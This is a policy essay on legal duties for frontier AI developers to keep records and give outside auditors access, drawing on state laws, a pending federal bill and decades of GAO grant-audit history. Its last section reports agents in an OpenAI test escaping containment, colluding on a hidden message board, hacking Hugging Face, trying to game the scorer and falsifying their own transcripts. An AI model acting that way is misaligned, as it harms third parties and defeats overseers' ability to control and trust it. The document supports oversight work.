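# Legal duties on AI developers to keep records and open them to outside auditors

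## Records, audits and the right of access

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, produce many records, including lists of the data they used, the settings of each training run, test results, accident reports and minutes of the meetings at which managers approved a release. Outsiders see very little of this. The question is whether a statute should require these companies to keep such records and open them to third-party auditors, or whether agency rules, conditions on public money or voluntary agreements are enough. A third-party auditor is an organisation that checks a company against a stated standard and is independent of both the company and the government. In legal usage, a frontier developer is a company that trains models with more computing power than a threshold set in the law.

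Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* surveys the American rules as of November 2026. Federal measures are voluntary. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none has passed. The binding rules come from the states. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has required large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and to report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Those audits begin in 2028.

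Whether AI developers must open their records to outside auditors became a pressing question in 2026. In July, agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refuses to give details of all the incidents it knows about. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and is dealing constructively with the state, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging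 Face Hack* (2026). On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models by agreement. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the Californian law, that risks that had been hypothetical became documented in the year after the law passed. OpenAI now backs a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would make outside reviews compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Much of the remaining dispute is over what the reviewers may demand to see.

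### The stages of a model's life and the records they leave

A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer first gathers text and code from the web, licensed collections, and material that earlier models generated. Staff then filter out duplicates and content they do not want the model to learn. This work leaves records of where each data set came from and what the filters removed.

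Pre-training comes next. The software has the model predict what follows a stretch of text, then adjusts the weights to improve the prediction slightly, and repeats this across trillions of words. Engineers set the model's size, the data mix and the code version beforehand in a run configuration. At intervals the system saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not lose the whole run. The developer then fine-tunes the model on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behavior that scores highly. Each round has its own configuration, scoring rules and checkpoints.

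All of this runs on costly chips, and the company keeps accounts of which job used how many of them for how long. The compute accounts carry legal weight, because they help decide whether a company is a frontier developer at all. In the text of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count along with the original run. An auditor can rebuild the total from the accounts:

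operations = number of chips × operations per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

Twenty thousand chips that each sustain 5 × 10^14 operations a second together perform 10^19 a second, and reach 10^26 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A developer that stops pre-training at 9 × 10^25 and then spends 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has passed the 10^26 threshold, but only someone with the compute records for both phases can tell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, instead defines the frontier by capability, as models no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition probably tracks the danger better, but the compute threshold is easier to check from records.

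Before release, the developer tests the model. Some tests measure dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. In others, called red-teaming, people attack the model's safeguards. The company's own staff may already be using the model by then, for programming or for research on its successor. This internal use is easy to overlook because the model is not yet public, but Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover it, arguing that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. The July attack, for example, came out of testing. Managers then decide whether to release the model. After release, usage logs record what customers ask for and what the model does.

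*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) pairs the records of each phase with checks that an auditor could run on them. The paper covers internal audit, which reports to the company's own board, but an outside auditor would want much the same evidence. Its list omits compute accounts and a separate stage for internal use, and both should be added.

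| Stage | Records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Origin and handling of each data set; filtering logs | Whether the filters caught the harmful material they were meant to catch |
| Training | Run configurations; history of code changes; compute accounts; checkpoints | Whether anyone made undocumented changes; whether total compute passes a legal threshold |
| Testing | Full results of capability tests; unredacted red-team reports | Whether testers pushed the model hard enough; whether fixes dealt with causes or only with particular prompts |
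| Internal use | Access logs; monitoring alerts; incident reports | Whether agents went beyond their permissions, and who noticed |
| Release decision | Board and committee minutes; risk limits | Whether a release went ahead over an unresolved objection |
| Public use | Usage logs; incident reports | Whether an incident led to any change in the model or its controls |

One of these checks can depend on a single file. A developer may test one version of a model and release a slightly different one, by mistake or otherwise. To detect this, Gomez and colleagues propose that the auditor compare the cryptographic fingerprints of the tested and released versions. These fingerprints are short codes that change if even one weight changes. If the company has deleted the tested version and never stored its fingerprint, nobody can make the comparison, even if the staff cooperate.

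### Keeping, access and publication

A record-keeping duty requires a company to create specified records and keep them for a set period. An access right entitles an outside party to inspect the company's records or systems, or to interview its staff. A duty to publish requires the company to make information public. People often call all three "transparency" without distinguishing them.

Suppose an agent under test reaches a stranger's server on 3 March, and the developer's systems delete session logs after thirty days. When an auditor arrives in June with a legal right to inspect everything, the logs are gone. Gomez and colleagues include a similar case in their sample audit findings, where the incident logs held too little of the conversation for a proper reconstruction and the standard deletion schedule had purged key data before the investigation began. Their sample remedy is to keep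 logs of flagged sessions longer, for example for ninety days. That is long enough for a prompt investigation, but a yearly audit requires a retention period longer than the gap between visits.

If the law requires the developer to keep the logs for five years but gives nobody a right to read them, the auditor gets a two-page summary from the team that ran the test. With a right to read the logs, the auditor can establish that the agent escaped and that an alert went unread for four days. But if nobody has to publish anything, the finding may go no further than the company's board, and other developers with the same kind of test environment may never hear of it. A duty to publish is the least effective on its own, because the developer could state that its March tests stayed within their limits and no reader could check.

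Before the Illinois act, American law relied mostly on publication. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the new audit requirement with reliance on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. Requiring developers to publish more would help only partly. Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or let a reader judge whether the company softened or withheld bad results; many of the missing details are legitimately confidential, and some need an expert to interpret them.

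The California Attorney General sent OpenAI subpoenas, which are court-enforceable orders to produce records. According to the California complaint, OpenAI responded largely with material it had already published, handing over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

A contract can also give an auditor access to information but limit what it may publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Apollo's team may talk to employees, but it may publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so.

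LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois measure as setting access, retention and publication requirements "for audit results". Such requirements can still leave a gap, because a company may keep the auditor's report for years without keeping the logs on which it is based.

### Four kinds of check

"Audit" is also used loosely. Brundage and colleagues use *verification* for confirming that a specific claim, such as a training compute figure, is true, and *evaluation* for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or the organisation that operates it. An audit in their sense draws on both and is a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims. A different distinction matters more for legal purposes. For example, a developer's framework might promise to test every new model for hacking ability before staff may use it.

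In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what its framework or the law requires. She lists the models that staff used during the year, looks for a test report on each, and compares the dates. Good records make this fairly mechanical. The weakness of this kind of audit is that a company that promised little will pass.

An assessment of adequacy examines whether what a developer has promised is good enough. It considers, for example, whether a promised test, done exactly as described, would catch a model that could break into a hospital's network, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These are matters of judgement, and the standards for them are still new. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would use yearly compliance audits for large developers and, for very large ones, ongoing assessments of adequacy by independent verification organisations (IVOs),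 which are private bodies licensed by the government. An IVO would have access to unredacted materials and records at any time, according to the section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

A model evaluation is narrower. For example, an evaluator might give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. She needs access to the model, and perhaps to a version without its safeguards, but not to the board's minutes. The result applies only to the version tested, under the conditions of the test. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about governance stay current longest and findings about models go out of date soonest, because both the models and the techniques for attacking them keep changing.

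A government inspection differs in that officials act under public powers. They can compel the company to produce records, and the inspection may lead to a penalty. Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release in cooperation with developers, but these were model evaluations rather than inspections in this sense. Brundage and colleagues credit the tests with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed.

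None of the four ensures that a company will act on bad news. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, has argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

### Where a duty can be written

A duty to keep records or open them to auditors can be set by a statute, a regulation, a condition in a grant or contract, or a voluntary agreement. Which of these is used determines who can change the duty later.

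A statute binds every company that meets its definition, whether or not the company agrees. Only the legislature can amend it, normally with the signature of the governor or president, though a court may strike it down and Congress may override a state statute with a federal one. Statutes are therefore slow to pass and hard to weaken. Members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It was still a bill in November.

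An agency writes regulations under a power granted by statute, and can change them within that power without going back to the legislature. The FRONTIER Act would set some rules in statute and leave others to regulation. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill sets size thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, which an Under Secretary could raise by rule, with a review at least every two years and a delay of at least 180 days before any change takes effect. The agency would also write the licensing rules for IVOs. By raising the thresholds, the Under Secretary could release a company from the duties that depend on them without a vote in Congress.

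An agency that funds research or buys software can make it a condition of the grant or contract that the recipient keep certain records and let auditors read them. The agency can change its terms for the next award, but to change a current one it generally needs the recipient's consent or a clause that already allows the change. These conditions do not apply to a developer that takes no public money and sells nothing to the government. Frontier developers do sell to governments, however, and Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence.

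A voluntary agreement covers only its signatories, who can renegotiate it or leave on whatever terms it allows. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A company that missed either date would break its word but, as far as the accord goes, no legal duty. OpenAI's contracts with its four assessors are firmer, but the public is not a party to them, and the terms vary. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI picks the employees whom Apollo may interview, while Transluce,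 another of the four, may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Agreements can take effect sooner than laws. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors in place a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. An agreement can also become binding. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was already considering whether to make the accord a binding regulation when the companies signed it.

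## What government auditors argued about grantees' records

For decades, the states, cities, universities and charities that receive US federal grants, known as grantees, have had to keep records and show them to auditors. Federal assistance grew from $6.7 billion in fiscal 1959 to an estimated $85 billion in fiscal 1979. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), called the General Accounting Office until 2004, is the audit office of Congress and is headed by the Comptroller General. According to its report *Grant Auditing* (1979), a government has less control over money that others spend on its behalf than over its own spending, and it uses audits to compensate. GAO's old reports and letters to Congress offer some support for a statute to open AI developers' records, but less than the wording of the grant laws suggests.

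### The two-part clause

Congress often used a two-part clause. OSHA's *Audits*, a page from the federal workplace safety agency, gives a typical example, section 25 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Subsection (a) requires everyone who receives a grant under the act to keep the records that the Secretary of Labor or the Secretary of Health and Human Services prescribes. These must include records that "fully disclose" the amount of grant money received, how the recipient used it, the project's total cost, and how much of that cost other sources paid. The recipient must also keep "such other records as will facilitate an effective audit". Subsection (b) gives the two Secretaries, the Comptroller General and their authorised representatives access to any of the recipient's books, documents, papers and records that are pertinent to the grant.

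An auditor needs the items about total cost and other sources to detect costs that were charged twice. Suppose a state labour department receives $100,000 to train safety inspectors. Its grant ledger shows $100,000 of instructors' pay, all supported by payslips. The department has also charged $40,000 of the same pay to a state training fund, but the grant ledger does not show the second charge. An auditor who can see the total cost and all the contributions finds that the department received $140,000 for a course that cost $100,000. The clause therefore covers some records about money that the federal government never paid.

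In Section 25, Congress set the minimum that a grantee's records must contain, and the Secretaries may require more but not less. The section sets no retention period. Auditors may read any record that bears on the grant, including a letter that the grantee was not required to keep. The Comptroller General can see these records without the consent of the Secretary whose programme he is examining, but the section does not let him decide which records grantees must keep. The scope of a word like "pertinent" can also be disputed, as it was for government contractors in *Bowsher v. Merck*.

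Congress sometimes gave auditors access to grantees' records without requiring grantees to keep any. The U.S. Code's *§ 4765. Review and audit*, enacted in January 1971, covers grants that help state and local governments train and manage their staff. It has an access sentence almost identical to the one in section 25, but no sentence about keeping records. If a city spends such a grant on a training course and keeps only the invoice, the auditor may read the invoice but cannot tell from it who, if anyone, attended. That section does not require the city to keep an attendance list. The agency that makes the grant decides whether to require one.

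Many other grant laws contain the full pair, with small changes. *15 USC 1368* follows the model closely. So does *42 USC 7611*, part of the Clean Air Act, which lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribe which records must be kept. *42 USC 4592* limits the record-keeping duty to awards made without competitive bidding, presumably because competition already limits the price somewhat. *42 U.S.C. § 3218. Records and audits* adds the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, to those who may examine the records.

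Drafters who copy the clause should not rely too heavily on "fully disclose". When government lawyers recodified the airport grants law, they cut "fully" as surplus, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. They also cut "books, documents, papers", reasoning that "records" includes them. On their reading, the listed items alone define the legal duty.

### What GAO asked Congress to put into law

In the summer of 1981 Congress was about to merge many grant programmes into block grants, lump sums that the states could spend with much less federal supervision. GAO (1981) wrote to Jack Brooks, chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, about the House and Senate bills, and attached a comparison of the audit and access clauses for twelve programmes. The clauses varied widely. The provisions on education, refugee education and Puerto Rican food aid gave GAO no access at all. Those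 on home energy aid let it read and copy a state's papers, but it could not ask for information that was "not readily available" or have information compiled in a new form. Several others referred to a general 1968 law on accounting for grants. Only the House provisions on community and migrant health centres spelled out a duty to establish and maintain records, and they left the details to the Secretary's regulations.

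GAO proposed one set of rules for all the programmes. Each state would carry out a financial and compliance audit at least every two years, under standards issued by the Comptroller General, and would examine economy and results at reasonable intervals. GAO argued that federal supervision was about to shrink, so Congress could fairly demand continuing evidence that the states had taken it over. It also argued that if grants with different audit rules flowed through the same state agency, auditors would duplicate each other's work at unnecessary cost. GAO's draft still left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, to write the regulations and allowed it to grant waivers and exemptions.

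The letter also proposed text on GAO's own access. It would let the Comptroller General see "any books, accounts, records, correspondence or other documents" that related to the programmes and were held or controlled by states, their political subdivisions or any of their grantees. The mention of grantees matters because a state may pass a health grant to a county, which passes it to a clinic, and the clinic then holds the papers that show how the money was spent. Under the draft, no recipient would have to create or prepare new records to comply.

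That limit is narrower than the energy provisions' limit, which GAO wanted to stop applying to the Comptroller General. A state could argue that a box of invoices in a distant warehouse is not readily available, but under GAO's text it would have to fetch the box because the invoices exist. Auditors could not demand a cost breakdown that nobody had drawn up under either wording.

The law that resulted is close to GAO's draft. U.S. Code's *§ 7304. Availability of records* entitles the Comptroller General to records on the 1981 programmes that are in the possession, custody or control of a state, a political subdivision or a grantee of either. The section, which dates from a 1982 recodification, has nothing equivalent to GAO's sentence about new records. The difference is probably small, since a state cannot make available a record that does not exist. Access rights of this kind also affected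 the reach of GAO's proposed subpoena power. When GAO testified on a bill to grant that power, it explained that it could subpoena non-federal bodies only where a law or agreement already gave it access.

GAO's 1981 letter therefore supports writing a uniform audit duty and an access right into statute, but it is weak support for a statutory record-keeping duty. GAO did not argue that Congress should tell the states which records to keep, or that an agency would choose them badly, and the letter's sentence on new records weighs against such a duty.

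A year earlier, GAO had been openly wary of new paperwork. In letters to members of the House about an airport grants bill, GAO (1980) asked for the repeal of a 1970 rule that required airports to send the Comptroller General copies of any independent audits of their grants. GAO had yet to receive a copy, and it knew of no rule that required airports to obtain such audits. The Federal Aviation Administration or its contractors audited the grants anyway.

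The same bill would have required airports in major traffic areas to document every year that they could not find the money elsewhere. GAO would have prescribed the form of the documents and designed a standard accounting system. About 550 airports had airline service, not counting those the bill would make ineligible, and more than 130 had commuter service. GAO thought most could supply the basic financial statements without much difficulty, because the local governments that ran them already wanted such statements. But to judge whether an airport had no other source of money, GAO would also need its borrowing limits, records of its efforts to get local funds, and details of how economically it operated. GAO expected the airports to spend time and money on this extra documentation, and it considered repeating it every year a burden in itself.

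GAO added that the agency making a grant usually specified any special documentation, so GAO could review the resulting records as an independent auditor. This arrangement is sensible because an auditor who designs the records has a stake in finding them adequate. On this point, GAO preferred agency practice to a statute that made the auditor specify the records. Other letters did not discuss grantees' records. In *Comments on H.R. 1503*, for example, Keller (1977) urged Congress to pass a bill defining when agencies should use contracts, grants or cooperative agreements.

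GAO's most useful precedent for AI comes from outside grant law. In a list of recommendations on which Congress had not yet acted, GAO (1976) asked for new powers over the makers of diagnostic products, such as blood-testing kits for laboratories. The Center for Disease Control estimated that a quarter of all diagnostic test results were unreliable. GAO wanted the Food and Drug Administration to have clear authority to register and inspect the manufacturers, order recalls, and obtain quality control, complaint and other records that would show whether a company was obeying the law. It thought the agency needed a clear mandate from Congress before it could regulate these products properly, a reason for legislation that applies whether or not a statute is more durable than a regulation. The manufacturers had accepted no grant, so no agency could require them to keep records as a condition of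 one. A frontier developer that takes no public money is in much the same position.

### What happened when auditors already had access

In its 1979 report, GAO noted that Congress and the agencies had consistently provided for audits of grantees' records, and it examined whether anyone carried them out. Its staff chose 73 grantees and subgrantees in Indiana, Kansas, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Washington because each had money from at least one of 30 programmes run by eight federal agencies. They then traced every audit of the grants these recipients had received in fiscal years 1974 to 1977. Fifty-three of the recipients had money from more than one federal agency, and one university drew on nearly 100 programmes of a single department.

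The 73 recipients received a total of about $3.7 billion in federal funds. Eighty percent of that money was not audited by a federal agency or by anyone acting for one. GAO observed that, at the same rate, almost $192 billion of the roughly $240 billion in grants awarded over the period would be unaudited.

That larger figure is only an illustration, and GAO said it had not drawn a statistical sample. The dollar share also depends heavily on a few large recipients. GAO reported that 43 of the 73 received between $1 million and $50 million, 24 received less, and six received more. Even if the 67 smaller recipients had all received the maximum for their size band, the other six would still have shared about $1.5 billion, or more than 40 percent of the total. Choosing a different six could have changed the 80 percent figure substantially. The counts of recipients are more reliable, and they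 also show serious gaps in auditing. Five recipients had no audit of any kind, and another twelve had gaps so large that GAO did not count them as audited. Of the remaining 56, 51 had only a partial check, or none, of whether they had followed the terms of their grants. Only one of the 73 recipients had a single comprehensive audit.

Neglect was only half of the problem. GAO's count of audits per recipient runs from none to more than 50:

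| Audits of fiscal 1974–77 grants | Recipients |
|---|---|
| More than 50 | 4 |
| 21 to 50 | 3 |
| 11 to 20 | 8 |
| 5 to 10 | 19 |
| 2 to 4 | 28 |
| 1 | 6 |
| None | 5 |

A grantee in Washington State had about $5.5 million from five agencies under 23 grants, and nobody audited any of them. Six organisations audited one nonprofit 19 times in less than two and a half years. One accounting firm did ten of those audits and had to review the same payroll system each time. One large Indiana city and the bodies it funded went through more than 700 audits in five years, which cost nearly $1.6 million in grant money, or roughly $2,300 each. None of them gave a comprehensive view of how the city managed its finances. By then city officials had lost patience. When the federal housing department wanted a fuller audit of one programme, a city official put the price at $105,000 and opposed it, and the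 department dropped the idea.

Agencies left some money unaudited and audited other money repeatedly because each looked only at its own grants. An auditor with only one grant's ledger cannot easily see that the grantee moved money or equipment into or out of another grant. GAO's best evidence for this was a private foundation it had examined earlier, which received $53 million from ten programmes between 1967 and 1974 and underwent at least 67 audits. Fifty-eight of these covered one grant each, and they generally missed that the foundation was overcharging programmes, splitting costs arbitrarily between federal accounts and transferring funds improperly. Two broader audits, which covered several grants, helped reveal these problems. This is one case, but it is a good comparison because both kinds of auditors examined the same organisation.

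The main causes GAO identified were rigid audit laws, agencies that did not coordinate, poor use of auditors' time (and perhaps too few auditors), and a government that never checked whether the grantees' own audits met federal needs. A missing right to see the records was not among them. Poor reporting made matters worse, since some audit reports gave a single total for federal money without naming the agencies it came from. An access right is of little use if nobody has the job of exercising it across the whole organisation. The same problem could arise at an AI developer if one reviewer sees only the model, another only the incident reports, and neither can compare the two.

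### Why GAO disliked fixed schedules

GAO blamed Congress for part of the waste. Some laws required auditors to examine particular grants every one, two or three years, regardless of the grant's size or what the last audit had found. GAO said it had long held that mandatory audits are "less productive than discretionary audits".

Its main example was the Community Services Administration, an anti-poverty agency that was legally required to get a yearly audit of every community action grant. Even recipients of as little as $170 a year had to obtain one. GAO reviewed 525 audit reports on 131 of the agency's grantees in the north-west and found that auditors had questioned no spending in about half of the reports. For one grantee, the auditors questioned $19,786 in the first year, $1,469 in the second, and nothing in the next four. Different agencies' deadlines could also lead to duplicate audits.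 An Ohio grantee had to report to the Community Services Administration within 180 days and to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) within 120. For some years HEW gave it an extension so that one audit could serve both agencies. In 1977 HEW refused to extend the deadline, and the grantee paid for two audits.

These figures are weaker evidence than GAO took them to be. A fall in questioned costs from $19,786 to nothing may mean that the later audits were pointless, or that the grantee became careful because it expected an audit every year. GAO did not follow similar grantees after their yearly audits stopped, so it could not tell which explanation was right. An audit that finds nothing wrong also has some value to the funder. The $170 grant is a stronger example, because no plausible deterrent effect could justify an audit that cost more than the grant.

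The report also contains evidence in favour of binding duties, though GAO did not present it that way. Audit coverage was best where a statute required the audit. Thirteen of the 73 recipients had money from the Community Services Administration, for which the law required yearly audits, and twelve of them had been audited. OMB also required grantees to obtain an audit at least every two years, but it did so in circulars, which are instructions to agencies. Five agency audit directors told GAO that they had no controls to ensure these audits took place. Many grantees apparently did not know about the rule, or ignored it because no agency had asked for an audit. Coverage was even lower under voluntary arrangements. Several agencies had agreed to audit Job Corps training centres for the Department of Labor, but the department's internal reports showed that only one of 60 centres was audited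 in 1976–77. Labor ended the agreements in January 1978. The comparison is rough, because the programmes differed and the Community Services Administration also pressed its grantees harder than most agencies did.

GAO still wanted some limit on discretion. It asked Congress to repeal the audit schedules tied to individual grants and instead set a reasonable interval within which each recipient must have an audit. Agencies would choose when to audit within that interval, sooner for risky recipients and later for reliable ones. GAO thought OMB's two-year interval suited most of the recipients it had studied. The two-year duty it proposed for the block grants in 1981 likewise set a fixed outer limit and left room for judgement within it.

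### One audit for each recipient

In July 1979, Comptroller General Elmer Staats described to a House subcommittee what happens when each federal grant is audited separately (Staats 1979). He gave the example of a city with 35 federal grants, where the accounts for those grants are only part of the city's accounting system. A federal auditor who comes to examine one grant also tests how the city handles cash, pays its bills and divides payroll costs. The next auditor comes for a different grant and repeats many of the same tests.

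Under a "single audit", one team would examine the city as a whole. It would test the city's procedures once, including those for keeping within federal restrictions on the use of the money, and would not go through each grant in detail. Federal auditors could rely on the team's report if it gave reasonable assurance that the city's systems protected federal money, and could do further work on their own agency's grant if they had cause for doubt. To make this possible, OMB would put one agency in charge of each recipient's audit and replace the more than 80 federal audit guides with a standard one. GAO also wanted a national list of recipients and their grants, since agencies often did not know which other agencies funded or audited the same grantee.

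The House Committee on Government Operations, in *Failure to Provide Effective Audits of Federal Grants* (1979), endorsed the plan and wanted it to cover nonprofits as well as governments. Brooks, who chaired the hearings, had said in his opening statement that he was convinced further directives from OMB would not be enough, according to the committee's published transcript. The committee decided against a separate federal agency for grant audits for the time being. It doubted that such an agency would have as much influence as one designated by OMB on the President's behalf, and it wanted the auditors to work closely with the new Inspectors General.

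The agencies mostly objected to losing control. Marjorie Fine Knowles, Inspector General at the Department of Labor, supported the goal but warned that a government-wide audit must not overlook the legitimate needs of individual agencies. EPA wanted an exception for its construction grants, which the committee refused. The Department of the Interior told GAO that voluntary cooperation was working, and that agencies' special audits would duplicate work anyway. But Interior and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had abandoned one such arrangement, in which Interior was to audit a housing programme on Indian reservations for the housing department. The housing department had complained that the audits were late, and Interior had replied that it lacked the staff.

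GAO and OMB found it harder to agree on payment. GAO wanted the government to stop paying for audits that ignored federal guidelines, because many of them were of little use to the agencies whose grants paid for them. OMB thought this too severe while state and local auditors were still developing their skills, and feared that audits with minor departures from the guidelines would go unpaid. GAO answered that it wanted to refuse payment only for the parts of an audit that did not meet the guidelines. The National State Auditors Association accepted this penalty, and the committee sided with GAO. Auditors outside the federal government also wanted a single guide. James Antonio, Missouri's state auditor, complained that the existing guides differed in approach and in how much information they required.

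Congress passed the Single Audit Act in October 1984 and rewrote it in July 1996, according to the U.S. Code (2015). The original act covered state and local governments, and the 1996 version added nonprofit bodies, as the committee had wanted in 1979. *31 USC 7506* requires the Comptroller General to review audit requirements in bills reported by House and Senate committees, and to notify the committee concerned if a requirement conflicts with the single audit. This review covers audits of bodies that receive federal awards, and would not stop several states from imposing different audits on the same AI developer.

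### The rules that grantees follow today

OMB's government-wide grant rules, the Uniform Guidance, now apply both parts of the old clause to federal awards generally. As revised in 2024, section 200.334 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires recipients to keep all records of an award for three years after they submit the final financial report, or longer if a lawsuit, claim or audit begins within that time. Sections 200.335 and 200.336 cover transferring records to the government and storing them electronically.

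Section 200.337 gives the awarding agency, Inspectors General, the Comptroller General and any intermediary that passed on the money access to all records pertinent to the award. It also gives them timely and reasonable access to the recipient's staff for interviews. Access lasts as long as the recipient holds the records, even after the retention period ends. Section 200.338 limits an agency's power to keep a recipient's records from the public.

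The rules are in several ways better drafted than section 25 of the 1970 act, which mentions neither a retention period nor interviews. They are also easier to change. In the same revision, OMB raised the yearly federal spending at which a recipient needs a single audit from $750,000 to $1 million. The Single Audit Act lets OMB adjust that figure, much as the FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary raise the thresholds for AI developers. A recipient that spends $800,000 a year therefore no longer needs a single audit, and Congress did not have to vote on the change. The recipient must still keep its records and open them on request.

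In *Grants Management*, Arkin (2023) told a Senate committee on GAO's behalf that duplicative requirements still diverted agencies' resources and added to recipients' work. Associations of state and local governments had told GAO that small localities might struggle with the extensive reporting rules for pandemic recovery money because they had fewer staff and less experience of federal procedures. The single audit also needed simplifying, and a standard template for the data recipients submit, tested by the Department of Health and Human Services, reduced time and duplication in completing and reviewing the audit documents. GAO had also recommended in 2021 that OMB issue its single audit guidance on time, and OMB replied that its 2022 edition had come out earlier than any in 15 years.

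Companies that can afford to train frontier models can hardly claim to be short of staff, so the Indiana city's complaint applies better to them. Illinois already requires a yearly audit, and if other states add audits under their own standards, a developer could have several teams testing the same systems against different guides.

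## What outside reviewers of AI developers have seen by agreement

The law requires recipients of public grants to open their records to inspection. No comparable duty required OpenAI to admit outsiders after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but by the end of that month three outside researchers were in its offices reading the agents' logs. Their report describes in detail what they could and could not see.

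### The review of the July attack

OpenAI asked two organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the reviewers as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. Redwood published the same report under the same title.

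OpenAI and the reviewers reached an agreement on 29 July, and the reviewers started work that evening. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the misconduct. The first six closely resemble questions that METR had published as a guide to such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. METR's guide also included whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things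 in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The agreement left out these questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June to 13 July, but the difference matters little because almost all the records the reviewers read date from 7 July or later. The cut-off mattered more, because it kept the reviewers from investigating two things that OpenAI disclosed later. At a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July.

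OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. ExploitGym's builders estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The reviewers found that agents stuck on such tasks had discovered a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off a cheat as an honest solution. The reviewers also found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

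### How complete the records were

The reviewers worked mainly from the message board and from transcripts. A transcript records one agent's actions along with its chain of thought, the running text in which a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI supplied these records in stages:

| Visit | Records available | What the reviewers could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more; all 1.2 million message-board entries, late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
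| 5–6 August | The same set, with more time to study it | How agents organised their work on the board; that the transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Which agents wrote and read which messages; that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. To find out how much they were missing, the reviewers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. The reviewers could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set, and OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

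For the third visit, OpenAI assembled a wider set made up of every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant days that contained the message board's address. When the reviewers repeated their test, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and linked another six to an agent in the set.

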